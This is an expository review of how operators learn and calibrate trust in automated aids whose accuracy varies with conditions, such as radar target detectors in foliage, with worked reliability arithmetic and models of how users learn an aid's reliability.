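# Automation whose reliability depends on conditions, and why users find it hard to learn

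## What it means for reliability to depend on conditions

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a judgement or recommendation to accept or reject. One common kind, the target detector, scans a photograph or radar image and marks anything that looks like a vehicle or a human figure. An operator then decides how much to trust each mark. Many automated aids have conditional reliability, meaning that they are accurate in some surroundings and poor in others. A detector that rarely errs over bare ground may do badly when the image contains trees. This is a problem for users because they cannot predict from an overall accuracy figure, even a carefully measured one, how well the aid will do on the image in front of them.

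Trees can make radar images harder to interpret. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) used radar images that a US Air Force F-15 had taken of a Scud missile launcher and two other vehicles at three sites in Florida. One site was fairly level open ground, about half grass and low vegetation and the rest bare sandy soil. At another, the vehicles stood on a road beside a line of trees 30 to 40 feet high. The third had scattered low bushes and short pines. The foliage caused difficulty even though it didn't hide the vehicles at any site, because trees send back strong radar returns of their own and cast radar shadows, and both can be mistaken for parts of a vehicle.

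The aid in that study computed a statistic for every pixel, roughly a measure of how far the pixel stood out from its background. It then kept the pixels above a threshold and grouped neighbouring ones into "regions of interest". A strongly reflecting tree can exceed the threshold as easily as a truck can. Raising the threshold removes trees but also loses some vehicles, while lowering it lets in more of both. See and colleagues warn that relaxing the criteria often produces more false reports than a fully automatic system can tolerate. Over bare soil, targets differ enough from the background that the exact setting hardly matters, but among trees that difference disappears and no setting works well. With one setting for whole missions, the aid reported between 0 and 51 regions per image.

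Clutter is background objects or texture that resemble or hide what the aid is meant to detect. It can include vehicles as well as vegetation. One of the other two vehicles was a German truck, which the flight planners chose as a "confuser" because it resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. The study does not quantify how much worse the aid was at the cluttered sites. See and colleagues wanted to know how people use an aid's marks, so they picked images that gave every site the same mix of useful and useless marks.

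Accuracy can also fall because an assumption behind the aid stops being true. One example comes from combat identification, the task of telling friend from foe before firing. A soldier points a device at a distant figure, and the device sends out a coded query. If the figure carries a working transponder, a small unit that replies automatically, the device shows "friend". If no reply comes, the device can show only "unknown". The "friend" signal is close to certain, but how strongly "unknown" suggests an enemy depends on how many friendly troops nearby have working transponders, which the device cannot measure.

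Suppose, for example, that there are 100 friendly and 100 hostile soldiers in an area, and 98 of the friendly ones have working transponders. Of the 102 people who don't reply, 100 are hostile, so a soldier who takes silence to mean "enemy" is right 98% of the time. Then an allied unit arrives without transponders, or batteries run down, and only 50 of 100 friendly soldiers can reply. Now 100 of the 150 silent people are hostile, so the same inference is right only 67% of the time.

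In air traffic control, a conflict detector projects each aircraft's path some minutes ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Projections based on filed flight plans are accurate only while the pilots follow those plans. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave controllers a simulated tool that was very reliable in normal traffic and less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft departed from their plans, and tested whether training on the difference helped. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, note that weather can affect the reliability of systems that propose ways out of a conflict, and mention sensor noise and hostile attack as other reasons an aid's reliability can change.

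A tool's reliability can depend on conditions whether or not its user can see them. A controller can often see the condition that makes the tool less reliable, because the storm or straying aircraft appears on the display, but a soldier has no such cue when the battery in someone else's transponder is flat.

### Conditional and average reliability

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is correct. Average reliability is that share over all cases, and conditional reliability is the share among cases that meet a stated condition, such as dense vegetation. A condition is any feature of the surroundings or the task that changes how often the aid is correct. For example, darkness is a condition for an ordinary camera but probably not for a radar.

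The average depends on the mix. For an aid that meets only open and cluttered scenes:

average reliability = (share of open scenes × reliability in open scenes) + (share of cluttered scenes × reliability in cluttered scenes)

A hypothetical detector is right in 95% of open scenes and 65% of cluttered ones, and two sites each use it on a thousand scenes.

| Place | Correct in open scenes | Correct in cluttered scenes | Correct overall |
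|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland, 80% open | 760 of 800 | 130 of 200 | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |
| Woodland, 80% cluttered | 190 of 200 | 520 of 800 | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

The average drops by 18 points although the aid has not changed. It can be anywhere from 65% to 95% depending on where the detector is used, so a figure of 89% from a field trial partly reflects the trial's terrain. The errors are also unevenly spread. On the grassland, 70 of the detector's 110 mistakes fall in the fifth of the scenes that are cluttered.

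A percentage correct does not distinguish misses, when the system fails to report a target that is there, from false alarms, when it reports a target that is not. The 2003 literature review *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, distinguishes both from "nuisance alerts", which are technically correct but useless because the controller is already handling the situation, so they take up attention without lowering reliability.

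How much a user should trust each of a detector's answers depends on how its mistakes divide between misses and false alarms. Suppose there are 100 cluttered scenes, 50 of them with a target, and two detectors that are each right in 65. The first misses 30 targets and raises 5 false alarms, so it is right 20 times out of 25 when it reports a target and 45 times out of 75 when it reports nothing. The second misses 5 targets and raises 30 false alarms, so it is right 45 times out of 75 when it reports a target and 20 times out of 25 when it reports nothing. A user who knows only that a detector is right 65% of the time in clutter cannot tell which of its two answers is less reliable.

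Users care about the split between misses and false alarms. See and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Becker, Hayes and Gorman had observers rate the tactical value of 16 target recognisers, which combined four hit rates (the share of real targets found) with four levels of false alarms. Only two scored above 50 out of 100, and both found at least 70% of the targets with no more than one false alarm per display. If clutter lowers an aid's hit rate or raises its false alarms past those limits, a user may find it worthless in clutter while still valuing it elsewhere.

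### Other reasons an aid's accuracy varies

Some error is random as far as the user can tell. The example detector is wrong in 5% of open scenes, and if nothing visible separates those scenes from the other 95%, the user can only expect one mistake in twenty. The 30-point gap between open and cluttered scenes is different because the user can see from the scene which figure applies. Errors that look random may also turn out to follow something observable, such as the angle of the sun, which becomes a condition once somebody notices the pattern.

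Gradual deterioration is a change over time, as when a lens collects dirt or a database goes out of date. An operator's earlier experience then loses value because the aid itself has changed. When accuracy depends on conditions, earlier experience keeps its value but doesn't apply until those conditions return. What an operator learned about the detector in open country last month is true again as soon as the trees thin out. The two are easy to confuse during a run of mistakes. An operator who drives from grassland into woodland sees the aid get worse, and may conclude that it is failing when it is behaving as it always has among trees. Strickland and colleagues treat the learner's task as tracking a hidden quantity whose true value may shift, which describes the operator well only until they connect the errors with the trees.

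Conditional reliability differs from the confidence that some aids report with each answer. Conditional reliability is a track record over many cases of a kind, whereas stated confidence is an output about one case and can be wrong like any other output. If the example detector's method of computing confidence ignores clutter, it might report "90% sure" for a cluttered scene, where it is right 65% of the time. But a good confidence estimate can be more specific than any track record, since it may separate an easy cluttered scene from a hard one. Such estimates could help users because, as McGuirl and Sarter (2006) argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, operators who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

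### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Users respond to an aid's reliability with both trust and behaviour, and it helps to distinguish the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work has adopted, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. The agent can be a machine or another human. Reliance, which some studies call dependence, is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output.

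People tend to rely on automation they trust, but not always. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it is worth. So seeing people ignore an aid in an experiment is not enough to show that they distrust it.

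Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997. Lee and See's example of trust going too far is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. For the opposite they point to operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Conditional reliability allows one person to do both with one aid, for instance by acting on the detector's marks in the woods and double-checking them needlessly in the open. (What a person "should" do also depends on how accurate that person would be alone.)

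Misuse and disuse are harder to measure than to define. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. After each slide, a "contrast detector" reported whether a soldier was present, and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers measured misuse as the share of slides students got wrong when the detector was wrong, which was 27%, and disuse as the share they got wrong when it was right, which was 13%.

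These measures are convenient but rather blunt. A student who followed a 90% reliable detector when a slide appeared too briefly to judge made a sensible choice, yet the scoring counts it as misuse whenever the detector was wrong. Some of the 27% must also be slides on which the student would have missed the soldier anyway. And because the figures pool all slides, they cannot show whether students relied on the aid in the scenes where it was reliable, which is what one would want to know about an aid that is good only in some conditions.

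### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration and resolution are two of the three properties Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits an aid's real capability. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the aid and what the aid can do. On their graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, good calibration lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

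Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts a system's functions or modes separately, rather than having one level of trust for the whole system. Some target aids, for example, both mark a region and name the type of vehicle in it, and an operator might come to trust the marks but doubt the names. People do not always make such distinctions. According to the *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of a pump's faulty display spread to the same pump's control system, which worked properly, but not to similar equipment that was independent of the pump.

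Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows momentary changes in an aid's capability as well as long-term ones. Lee and See explicitly include changes of situation or context that affect what the aid can do. In their sense, a detector's capability changes when it moves from open ground into trees, even though its software stays the same. For conditional reliability, this property matters most, and people's trust can lack it while appearing well calibrated.

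Suppose an operator on the grassland has watched the example detector long enough to know that it is right 89% of the time, and trusts it to that degree in every scene. She is calibrated on average, because her average trust equals the aid's average reliability. But in open scenes, where the aid is right 95% of the time, she trusts it 6 points too little, and in cluttered scenes, where it is right 65% of the time, she trusts it 24 points too much. These errors cancel only because open scenes are four times as common. If the army moves her to the woodland, her trust of 89% will be too high even on average, because the aid is right only 71% of the time there.

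A gloomier colleague on the same grassland puts the aid's reliability at 85% in the open and 55% in clutter. He is 10 points too low in both conditions, so by the test of average trust he is worse calibrated than she is. His average error is nearly the same as hers (10 points against 9.6, weighting her two errors by how often each occurs). But his resolution is perfect, because his trust falls by 30 points from the open to clutter, as the aid's reliability does. If he has time to check only some of the detector's reports, he will check the less reliable ones, whereas she has no reason to prefer one report to another.

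Good resolution can also go with poor specificity. Suppose someone spends a month in each place, and his trust settles at 89% on the grassland and then at 71% in the woodland, exactly matching the two averages. Within either month his trust does not change from one scene to the next, so he is about as badly placed as the first operator when a patch of thick scrub comes up. A questionnaire at the end of each month would not show this problem, and he would look excellent. The same is true of any study that asks people how much they trust an aid only once, after a block of mixed trials.

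There is some evidence from working life that people will accept an aid's weaknesses. The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* discuss Short-Term Conflict Alert, a warning system in several European control centres, which controllers had come to accept and rely on despite known reliability problems. The *Guidelines* conclude that controllers will trust automation so long as they understand its limits and can see its benefits. That is plausible, but it rests on a survey of attitudes, which cannot show whether controllers who say they know a tool's limits discount its alerts in the right situations.

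### Trust as a probability for the situation

The comparisons above put trust and reliability on the same percentage scale. Lee and See's definition does not strictly justify this, because it treats trust as an attitude, which has no obvious unit. A rating of 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, for example, is neither above nor below 89%. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's 1998 model, Argument-based Probabilistic Trust, removes this difficulty. As Dzindolet and colleagues summarise it, the model defines trust as the perceived probability that the system will be reliable, given certain situations. Trust is therefore a person's prediction of reliability, whereas earlier theory, notably Bonnie Muir's, had treated it as something that rises and falls with that prediction.

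The phrase about situations matters most. The operator who says 89% everywhere has estimated P(correct), the chance that the aid is right in a scene picked at random from the grassland. The model instead uses P(correct | situation), the chance that the aid is right given what she can see of this scene. For the example detector, that chance is 0.95 or 0.65 and never 0.89, so her estimate is accurate only as an average over scenes. Lee and See credit the same 1998 work with the idea of resolution, which fits because once trust is a probability for each situation, it is natural to ask how widely those probabilities vary.

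Defining trust as predicted reliability omits its emotional side, which Lee and See insist on. Strickland and colleagues count judgements of reliability as only one component of trust, though a particularly important one. An operator who believes the detector is right 95% of the time in the open may still dislike handing over the decision. Dzindolet and colleagues object that predicted reliability, whether it is trust or only accompanies it, should not be expected to predict by itself whether people use an aid. A prediction of 65% means little until the person compares it with some standard, such as their own chance of being right.

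## When relying on the aid is right: comparing it with the person in the same conditions

An aid's reliability does not settle whether a person should rely on it. The alternative is usually the person's own judgement, which also gets better or worse with the conditions. For a user who must choose one judgement or the other, and for whom all errors cost the same, the rule is:

rely on the aid in a condition if P(aid correct | condition) > P(person correct | condition)

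The example detector is right in 95% of open scenes and 65% of cluttered ones. Suppose an operator without it is right in 85% of the same open scenes and 75% of the same cluttered ones. She should use the detector's answer in open scenes and her own in cluttered ones. On the grassland, where 80% of scenes are open, this makes her right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of scenes.

| Place | Always rely on the aid | Never rely on it | Switch by condition |
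|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland, 80% open | 89% | 83% | 91% |
| Woodland, 80% cluttered | 71% | 77% | 79% |

Switching beats the better of the two blanket policies by only 2 points in each place, because most scenes there are of one kind and the better blanket policy already suits them. The gain is 5 points where the two kinds are equally common. Carrying a habit from one place to the other makes a larger difference. An operator who learned on the grassland to accept every answer, and still does so in the woodland, is right 71% of the time, less often than she would be without the detector. An operator who switches can use the same policy in both places.

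She also doesn't need perfectly calibrated estimates to follow the rule. If she thinks the detector is right in 88% of open scenes and 50% of cluttered ones, both estimates are too low, but each is on the correct side of her own accuracy, so she still makes every choice correctly.

### Unequal costs and combined judgements

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the user should compare expected harm, not error rates. Suppose that in 100 cluttered scenes, half of them with a target, the detector's 35 errors are 5 misses and 30 false alarms, while the operator's 25 errors are 20 misses and 5 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as two false alarms, the detector's errors do 2 × 5 + 30 = 40 units of harm and hers do 2 × 20 + 5 = 45. She should then rely on the detector in clutter, although it is wrong more often than she is. The same is true whenever a miss does more than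 about 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the detector's errors were instead 30 misses and 5 false alarms, no increase in the harm done by a miss would justify relying on it.

The rule also assumes that she must rely on either herself or the detector for a whole condition. She can do better if she sees the detector's answer and also has a sense of how sure she is. Suppose that in half of the cluttered scenes she has a clear view and is right 95% of the time, and in the other half she is nearly guessing and is right 55% of the time. Her average is still 75%. If the detector is right 65% of the time in both halves, she can reach 80% by trusting herself in the clear half and the detector in the other. So an aid that is less accurate than she is in clutter can still help her there. But the gain depends on the detector making its errors in different scenes from hers. If the detector is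 also just guessing in the scenes she finds hard, relying on it there gains her nothing.

Such gains are hard to get in practice. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites several experiments in which people working with an aid were less accurate than the aid alone, because they overruled it when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that the detection threshold that makes an aid most accurate by itself does not always make the person and aid most accurate together.

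### When clutter hurts the person too

Clutter often makes the task harder for people as well as machines. If the operator's accuracy in clutter were 60% instead of 75%, the detector would be more accurate than the operator there, even though it is 30 points worse than in the open. An aid's poor accuracy in some condition is therefore not enough reason to ignore it.

Fixed cut-offs have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a review by Wickens and Dixon that puts the cut-off at about 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may do more harm than good. That may be a fair rule of thumb for many tasks, but it can't hold for all of them. See and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Weisgerber and Savage in which people sorted infrared images of ships into seven classes. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time,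 and an aid that was right only half the time improved people's accuracy. But a follow-up by Kibbe and Weisgerber found a significant benefit only from aids that were 70% or 90% accurate.

In their own radar study, See and colleagues measured how much foliage impairs people's performance. They asked 12 observers, none of whom had used radar operationally, to click on the missile launcher in each image and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Every image contained the launcher. Each observer saw 180 images twice, once with four cue boxes drawn on each image and once without. In a third of the cued images, all four boxes marked background. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the similar-looking truck, and in the rest, three boxes marked all three vehicles.

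| Share of launchers correctly located | Open ground | Line of trees | Scattered trees and bushes | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| All four cues false | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck cued | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles cued | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

Without help, observers were 32 points less accurate among the scattered trees than on open ground, and took more than twice as long to answer. An aid that located the launcher 70% of the time everywhere would have been a poor substitute for them on open ground and a good one among the scattered trees. Overall accuracy was 79% with or without cues. See and colleagues conclude that accurate cues help most in heavy clutter, since marking all three vehicles was associated with a 19-point gain among the scattered trees and a 9-point loss in the open. They also conclude that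 an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid.

Both conclusions are plausible, but the comparison behind them is weaker than it looks. Each of the three kinds of cue appeared on a different set of images, depending on what the detection software had picked out, while the "no cues" row averages all the images from a site. Images on which the software missed every vehicle may have been harder for people too. Observers performed perfectly on open ground when every cue was false, which the false cues are very unlikely to have caused.

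The confidence ratings are more worrying because, among the scattered trees, cues raised average confidence from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy stayed about the same (63% without cues, 62% with them). Someone who feels surer without being more accurate will find it harder to know when to overrule an aid.

### Perceived utility

Nobody in the field knows the true accuracies that the rule compares. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people instead compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and that the result is the aid's "perceived utility". If people believe that the aid is more reliable, its perceived utility is high and they tend to use it. Improving an aid therefore will not increase its use until people believe that it is more reliable than they are.

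People tend to overrate their own ability and, at first, machines as well. In one of the soldier-spotting experiments, researchers told students that their aid was imperfect and asked how many mistakes it would make on 200 slides. Students who expected help from a computer predicted about 14 on average, or 93% accuracy. Those who expected a previous participant's answers predicted about 46.

With an aid whose reliability depends on conditions, these errors can lead a user to do the opposite of what the rule recommends. Suppose the operator on the grassland assumes that the detector has its average accuracy of 89% in every scene, and overestimates her own accuracy by 7 points, putting it at 92% in the open and 82% in clutter. She will trust herself in the open, where the detector is better, and the detector in clutter, where she is better. She will then be right in 81% of scenes, fewer than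 if she always relied on the detector (89%) or never did (83%). If she judged her own accuracy correctly, she would rely on the detector everywhere and be right in 89%.

Another version of the soldier-spotting experiment suggests how strongly people can prefer their own judgment. Students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students told that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

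Students' mistaken comparison of the aid's accuracy with their own only partly explains why they didn't rely on it. In one of these experiments, 23% of students wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves, but others felt that they ought to be paid for their own work, a reason unrelated to accuracy. In a later experiment, reporting the aid's better record after each slide or at the end reduced disuse. Because students made one choice for all the slides, these results don't show whether they would have accepted the aid's help on the hard ones alone.

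### Whether difficulty raises or lowers reliance

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, set out two ways in which a harder task could affect reliance. People may notice that they are struggling and rely on the aid more. Or the aid may also do worse and make visible errors, so that people trust it less and rely on it less. In terms of perceived utility, difficulty lowers people's view of both their own performance and the aid's, and reliance depends on which falls further.

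In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues found that students relied less on an aid when problems were harder. Working online, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, while an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. A problem was hard when turning left and turning right would leave nearly the same distance between the ships. Caskade's advice on which way to turn was never wrong on easy problems, but it was wrong on 27% of medium ones and 41% of hard ones. Students followed it 80.6% of the time on easy problems, 73.4% on medium ones and 64.3% on hard ones. The researchers had predicted that reliance would increase with difficulty. They infer that students noticed Caskade's errors from the scores they saw after each trial and lost trust in it.

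That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the students rated their trust only once, at the end. The way the study measured reliance could explain the result more simply. It counted students as following the advice whenever they did what Caskade recommended, even if they would have done so anyway. A competent student and an aid that is never wrong will mostly agree on easy problems, so agreement would drop on harder ones even if students ignored the aid throughout. It is also unclear whether students were wrong to follow the aid less, because the experiment had no unaided trials to show whether they or Caskade did better on hard problems.

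The same paper tested two ways of making the aid more transparent. In the second experiment, half the students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation. This did not significantly change how often they followed the recommendations (75.3% against 72.2%) or how safely they steered. The display may have had no effect because it understated the difference in Caskade's accuracy between hard and easy problems. It showed 65–69% confidence on hard problems and 75–80% on easy ones, while Caskade's true accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%.

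In the first experiment, 72 students were told in the instructions that Caskade now took account of the navigation rule that favours passing behind the other ship. They followed 61% of its correct advice to break that rule by turning left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% for an earlier version and attribute the increase to the explanation, but the algorithm had also changed. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement.

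Patton's second experiment suggests the opposite. Fifty people watched a screen of moving ships and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing their own. The aid highlighted suspicious ships, and these included the hostile one 89% of the time with 5 ships on the screen but only 62% with 20. After practising with and without the aid, participants could choose on each trial whether to switch it on.

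| Number of other ships | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the aid | 36% | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| Correct with the aid | 54% | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 52% | 55% | 59% | 63% |

The aid became less accurate as ships were added, but people used it slightly more. This trend is weak, since use did not differ significantly in a test across all four levels, although it did in a direct comparison of 5 ships with 20. The increase was sensible, or at least harmless, because people's own accuracy fell too. The aid raised their accuracy by 18 points with 5 ships and 19 points with 20, so it helped about as much even though its own accuracy had dropped 27 points. By the reliance rule, the typical participant should have switched it on every time at every level.

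In Patton's third experiment, with 86 participants, adding ships to the task changed people's confidence in themselves more than their trust in the aid. They chose the aid on 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. From 2 ships to 28, their trust in it rose from 3.2 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, while their self-confidence fell from 3.3 to 2.2. This is what perceived utility predicts, although the gap between trust and self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variation in use. In Patton's first experiment, a warehouse task, the harder version made people less accurate but did not significantly lower their self-confidence, and they used the aid about as often as in the easier version.

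Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task separately from the aid's reliability, so they come closer to isolating how difficulty affects the person. Students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, some clear and some borderline, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. In the first experiment, accuracy on the borderline shapes was 8 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, compared with 4 points lower on the clear ones. This supports the idea that people rely on an aid more when they find the task hard. It is also better evidence than how often people agreed with the aid, because it measures how much the advice changed their answers.

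The reliable aid helped the students little overall. In the first experiment, it raised their accuracy on borderline shapes by about 1 point over working alone, which was not significant. In the second, where the kind of help changed from trial to trial, it helped noticeably on borderline shapes but not at all on clear ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the aids made decisions more efficient, using the ratio

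C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

where F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. A value above 1 means that they respond faster with the aid, and a value below 1 means that it slows them down. For the most part the ratio did not differ significantly from 1. In the first experiment it was higher for borderline shapes than for clear ones, but that difference vanished when the kinds of help were mixed. The 50% aid, which in a two-way choice is no better than a coin, made people slower than having no aid. Even advice that a person ought to ignore can therefore cost time.

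These studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Zhang and colleagues held the aid's quality steady as the task got harder, and people relied on it more. In Patton's second experiment the aid got worse. The number of ships was obvious, but the aid's failures were hard to see because participants learned only whether their own answer was right, never which ship was hostile. In the collision task the difficulty was subtle, but each trial's score gave students a chance to notice bad advice. Reliance may rise with difficulty when people can see that the task is hard, and fall when they can see that the aid is failing. This is a guess, because no single experiment here varied both.

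### Errors on easy cases

People notice an aid's errors most easily when they already know the answer. In work cited by Zhang and colleagues, Madhavan and colleagues tested in 2006 whether such errors reduce trust more than other errors do. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the easy errors were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

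Under the reliance rule, this is often a mistake. An error on an easy case does little harm, because the person can overrule it, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the aid is bad at hard cases. If a human colleague missed something obvious, it would be reasonable to doubt them on harder questions, but what is easy for a person can be hard for a machine. The example detector loses 30 points in clutter while the operator loses only 10, so she can spot many of its errors there at a glance. If those errors make her stop using the detector altogether, she will also lose its help in the open, where it is right 10 points more often than she is.

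## How people learn one level of reliability from experience

To choose between her own answer and an aid's, a user needs some idea of how often the aid is right. If nobody tells her, she has to estimate it from the cases she sees, which is slow even if she keeps an exact tally. Suppose the aid is right 75% of the time and its errors are scattered at random. After 20 cases, her tally could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and halving that gap would take four times as many cases. Real users don't keep exact tallies, and the aid's reliability may change before they have learned it.

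### Estimates after every case

The most detailed record of this learning comes from three experiments with a simulated naval display. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues reported two of them in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022), and the same group reported the third elsewhere. Students at the University of Western Australia saw vessels as small white circles on a map of the sea. They sorted each highlighted vessel into one of six types using a set of rules, and rated their confidence. An automated aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. Next they saw the correct answer beside their own and the aid's, feedback that few real operators get as quickly or as often. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

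The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, the aid was right for 90% of the first 40 vessels in one group and 60% in another, then for 75% of the next 80 in both groups. In another experiment, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels for two groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%, and stayed at 75% for a third group. In the last experiment, students read in the instructions that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and it was for the first 40 vessels. Its reliability then fell to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, for the next 40 vessels and returned to 90% for the remaining 80. The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so students had only one level to learn at any moment.

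On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true level with a lag and never fully reached it. After a spell of low reliability, they went on giving lower estimates even once the aid had recovered. Like the gloomier operator on the grassland, they responded to differences in reliability but misjudged its level. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates users' sensitivity and calibration separately, while varying how much experience they have of an aid and how noticeable its errors are.

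The aid's latest answer had a particularly large effect on students' estimates of its reliability. This was a mistake in these experiments, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each small set of vessels, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. In the 90% phases of the last experiment, the aid was wrong exactly once in every ten vessels, so after that error it was certain to be right for the rest of the set. Students could hardly have known this, and their habit may serve them well outside the laboratory. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that suddenly makes a good aid unreliable. An operator who weighs recent errors heavily will adapt much faster than one who gives equal weight to years of past answers.

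Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications, as Dzindolet and colleagues' idea of perceived utility predicts. But a period of low reliability made the students' reliability estimates and acceptance rates diverge.

### The delta rule

Strickland and colleagues took the estimates of 240 students from all three experiments and compared seven models of how people might have produced them, plus a baseline with no learning. One of the simplest is the delta rule:

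r(t) = r(t−1) + α[outcome − r(t−1)]

Here r(t) is the estimate after case t, and the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how far the outcome was from what the user expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate.

Suppose a user begins with an estimate of 0.70 and has a learning rate of 0.2. The aid is right, then wrong, then right again:

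- Right: 0.70 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.76
- Wrong: 0.76 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.76) = 0.608
- Right: 0.608 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.608) = 0.686

The error takes 15 points off her estimate, while the two correct answers add only 6 and 8, because an error is the bigger surprise to someone who expects the aid to be right. Their order also matters. She would have finished at 72% if the error had come first, and at 65% if it had come last. The rule is equivalent to a weighted average in which older outcomes count for less. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%.

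Any single learning rate is a compromise between speed and steadiness. Suppose a user correctly believes that an aid is 95% reliable, and its reliability then drops to 55%. After 40 cases, her estimate will still be 67% on average if her learning rate is 0.03, and 82% if it is 0.01. A rate of 0.35 would bring her estimate down to about 60% within five cases, but it would also make her overreact to chance. If an aid's reliability stayed at 75%, her estimates would typically swing about 20 points either side of that figure, compared with about 5 points at a rate of 0.03.

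### Learning at two speeds

One way to avoid this compromise is to learn at both speeds. In the model that Strickland and colleagues call the "two-kernel" delta rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, which start at the same value. She normally reports the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one.

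For the group whose aid switched between 95% and 55%, starting at 95%, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the threshold. Someone with those values and a starting estimate of 80% would respond to two errors and a correct answer like this:

| Aid's answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
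| Wrong | 78% | 52% | 26 points | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 34% | 41 points | 34% |
| Right | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 76% |

The first error barely changes her estimate, the second cuts it by more than half, and one correct answer almost restores it. The model can therefore produce both the strong reaction to recent outcomes and the slow drift towards the true level seen in the students' estimates. The ordinary delta rule did not reproduce both well. The best-fitting learning rates made the reaction to the latest outcome too weak, and higher rates distorted the long-term drift.

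### A fixed true level, and other alternatives

The Bayesian model assumes that the aid has one true reliability that never changes. In it, the estimate is:

(p + number of correct answers) / (p + q + number of cases)

The values p and q represent the person's initial belief, as if she had already seen the aid give p correct answers and q wrong ones. Suppose p is 3 and q is 1, so her initial estimate is 75%. After 40 cases with 38 correct answers, her estimate is 41/44, or 93%. If the aid then gets only 22 of the next 40 right, her estimate falls to 63/84, or 75%, although the aid was right in only 55% of those recent cases. One more error would then lower her estimate by less than a percentage point. This method works well if the aid's reliability is fixed, but it cannot produce a strong reaction to the latest outcome, because it weights every outcome equally.

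Gallistel and colleagues proposed a different model in 2014, based on the maxim "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold. She then considers whether the aid's reliability has changed. If she decides that it has, she marks a "change point" and bases her new estimate only on what has happened since that point. She can also reconsider the last change point and remove it. Her estimates therefore tend to move in occasional large steps.

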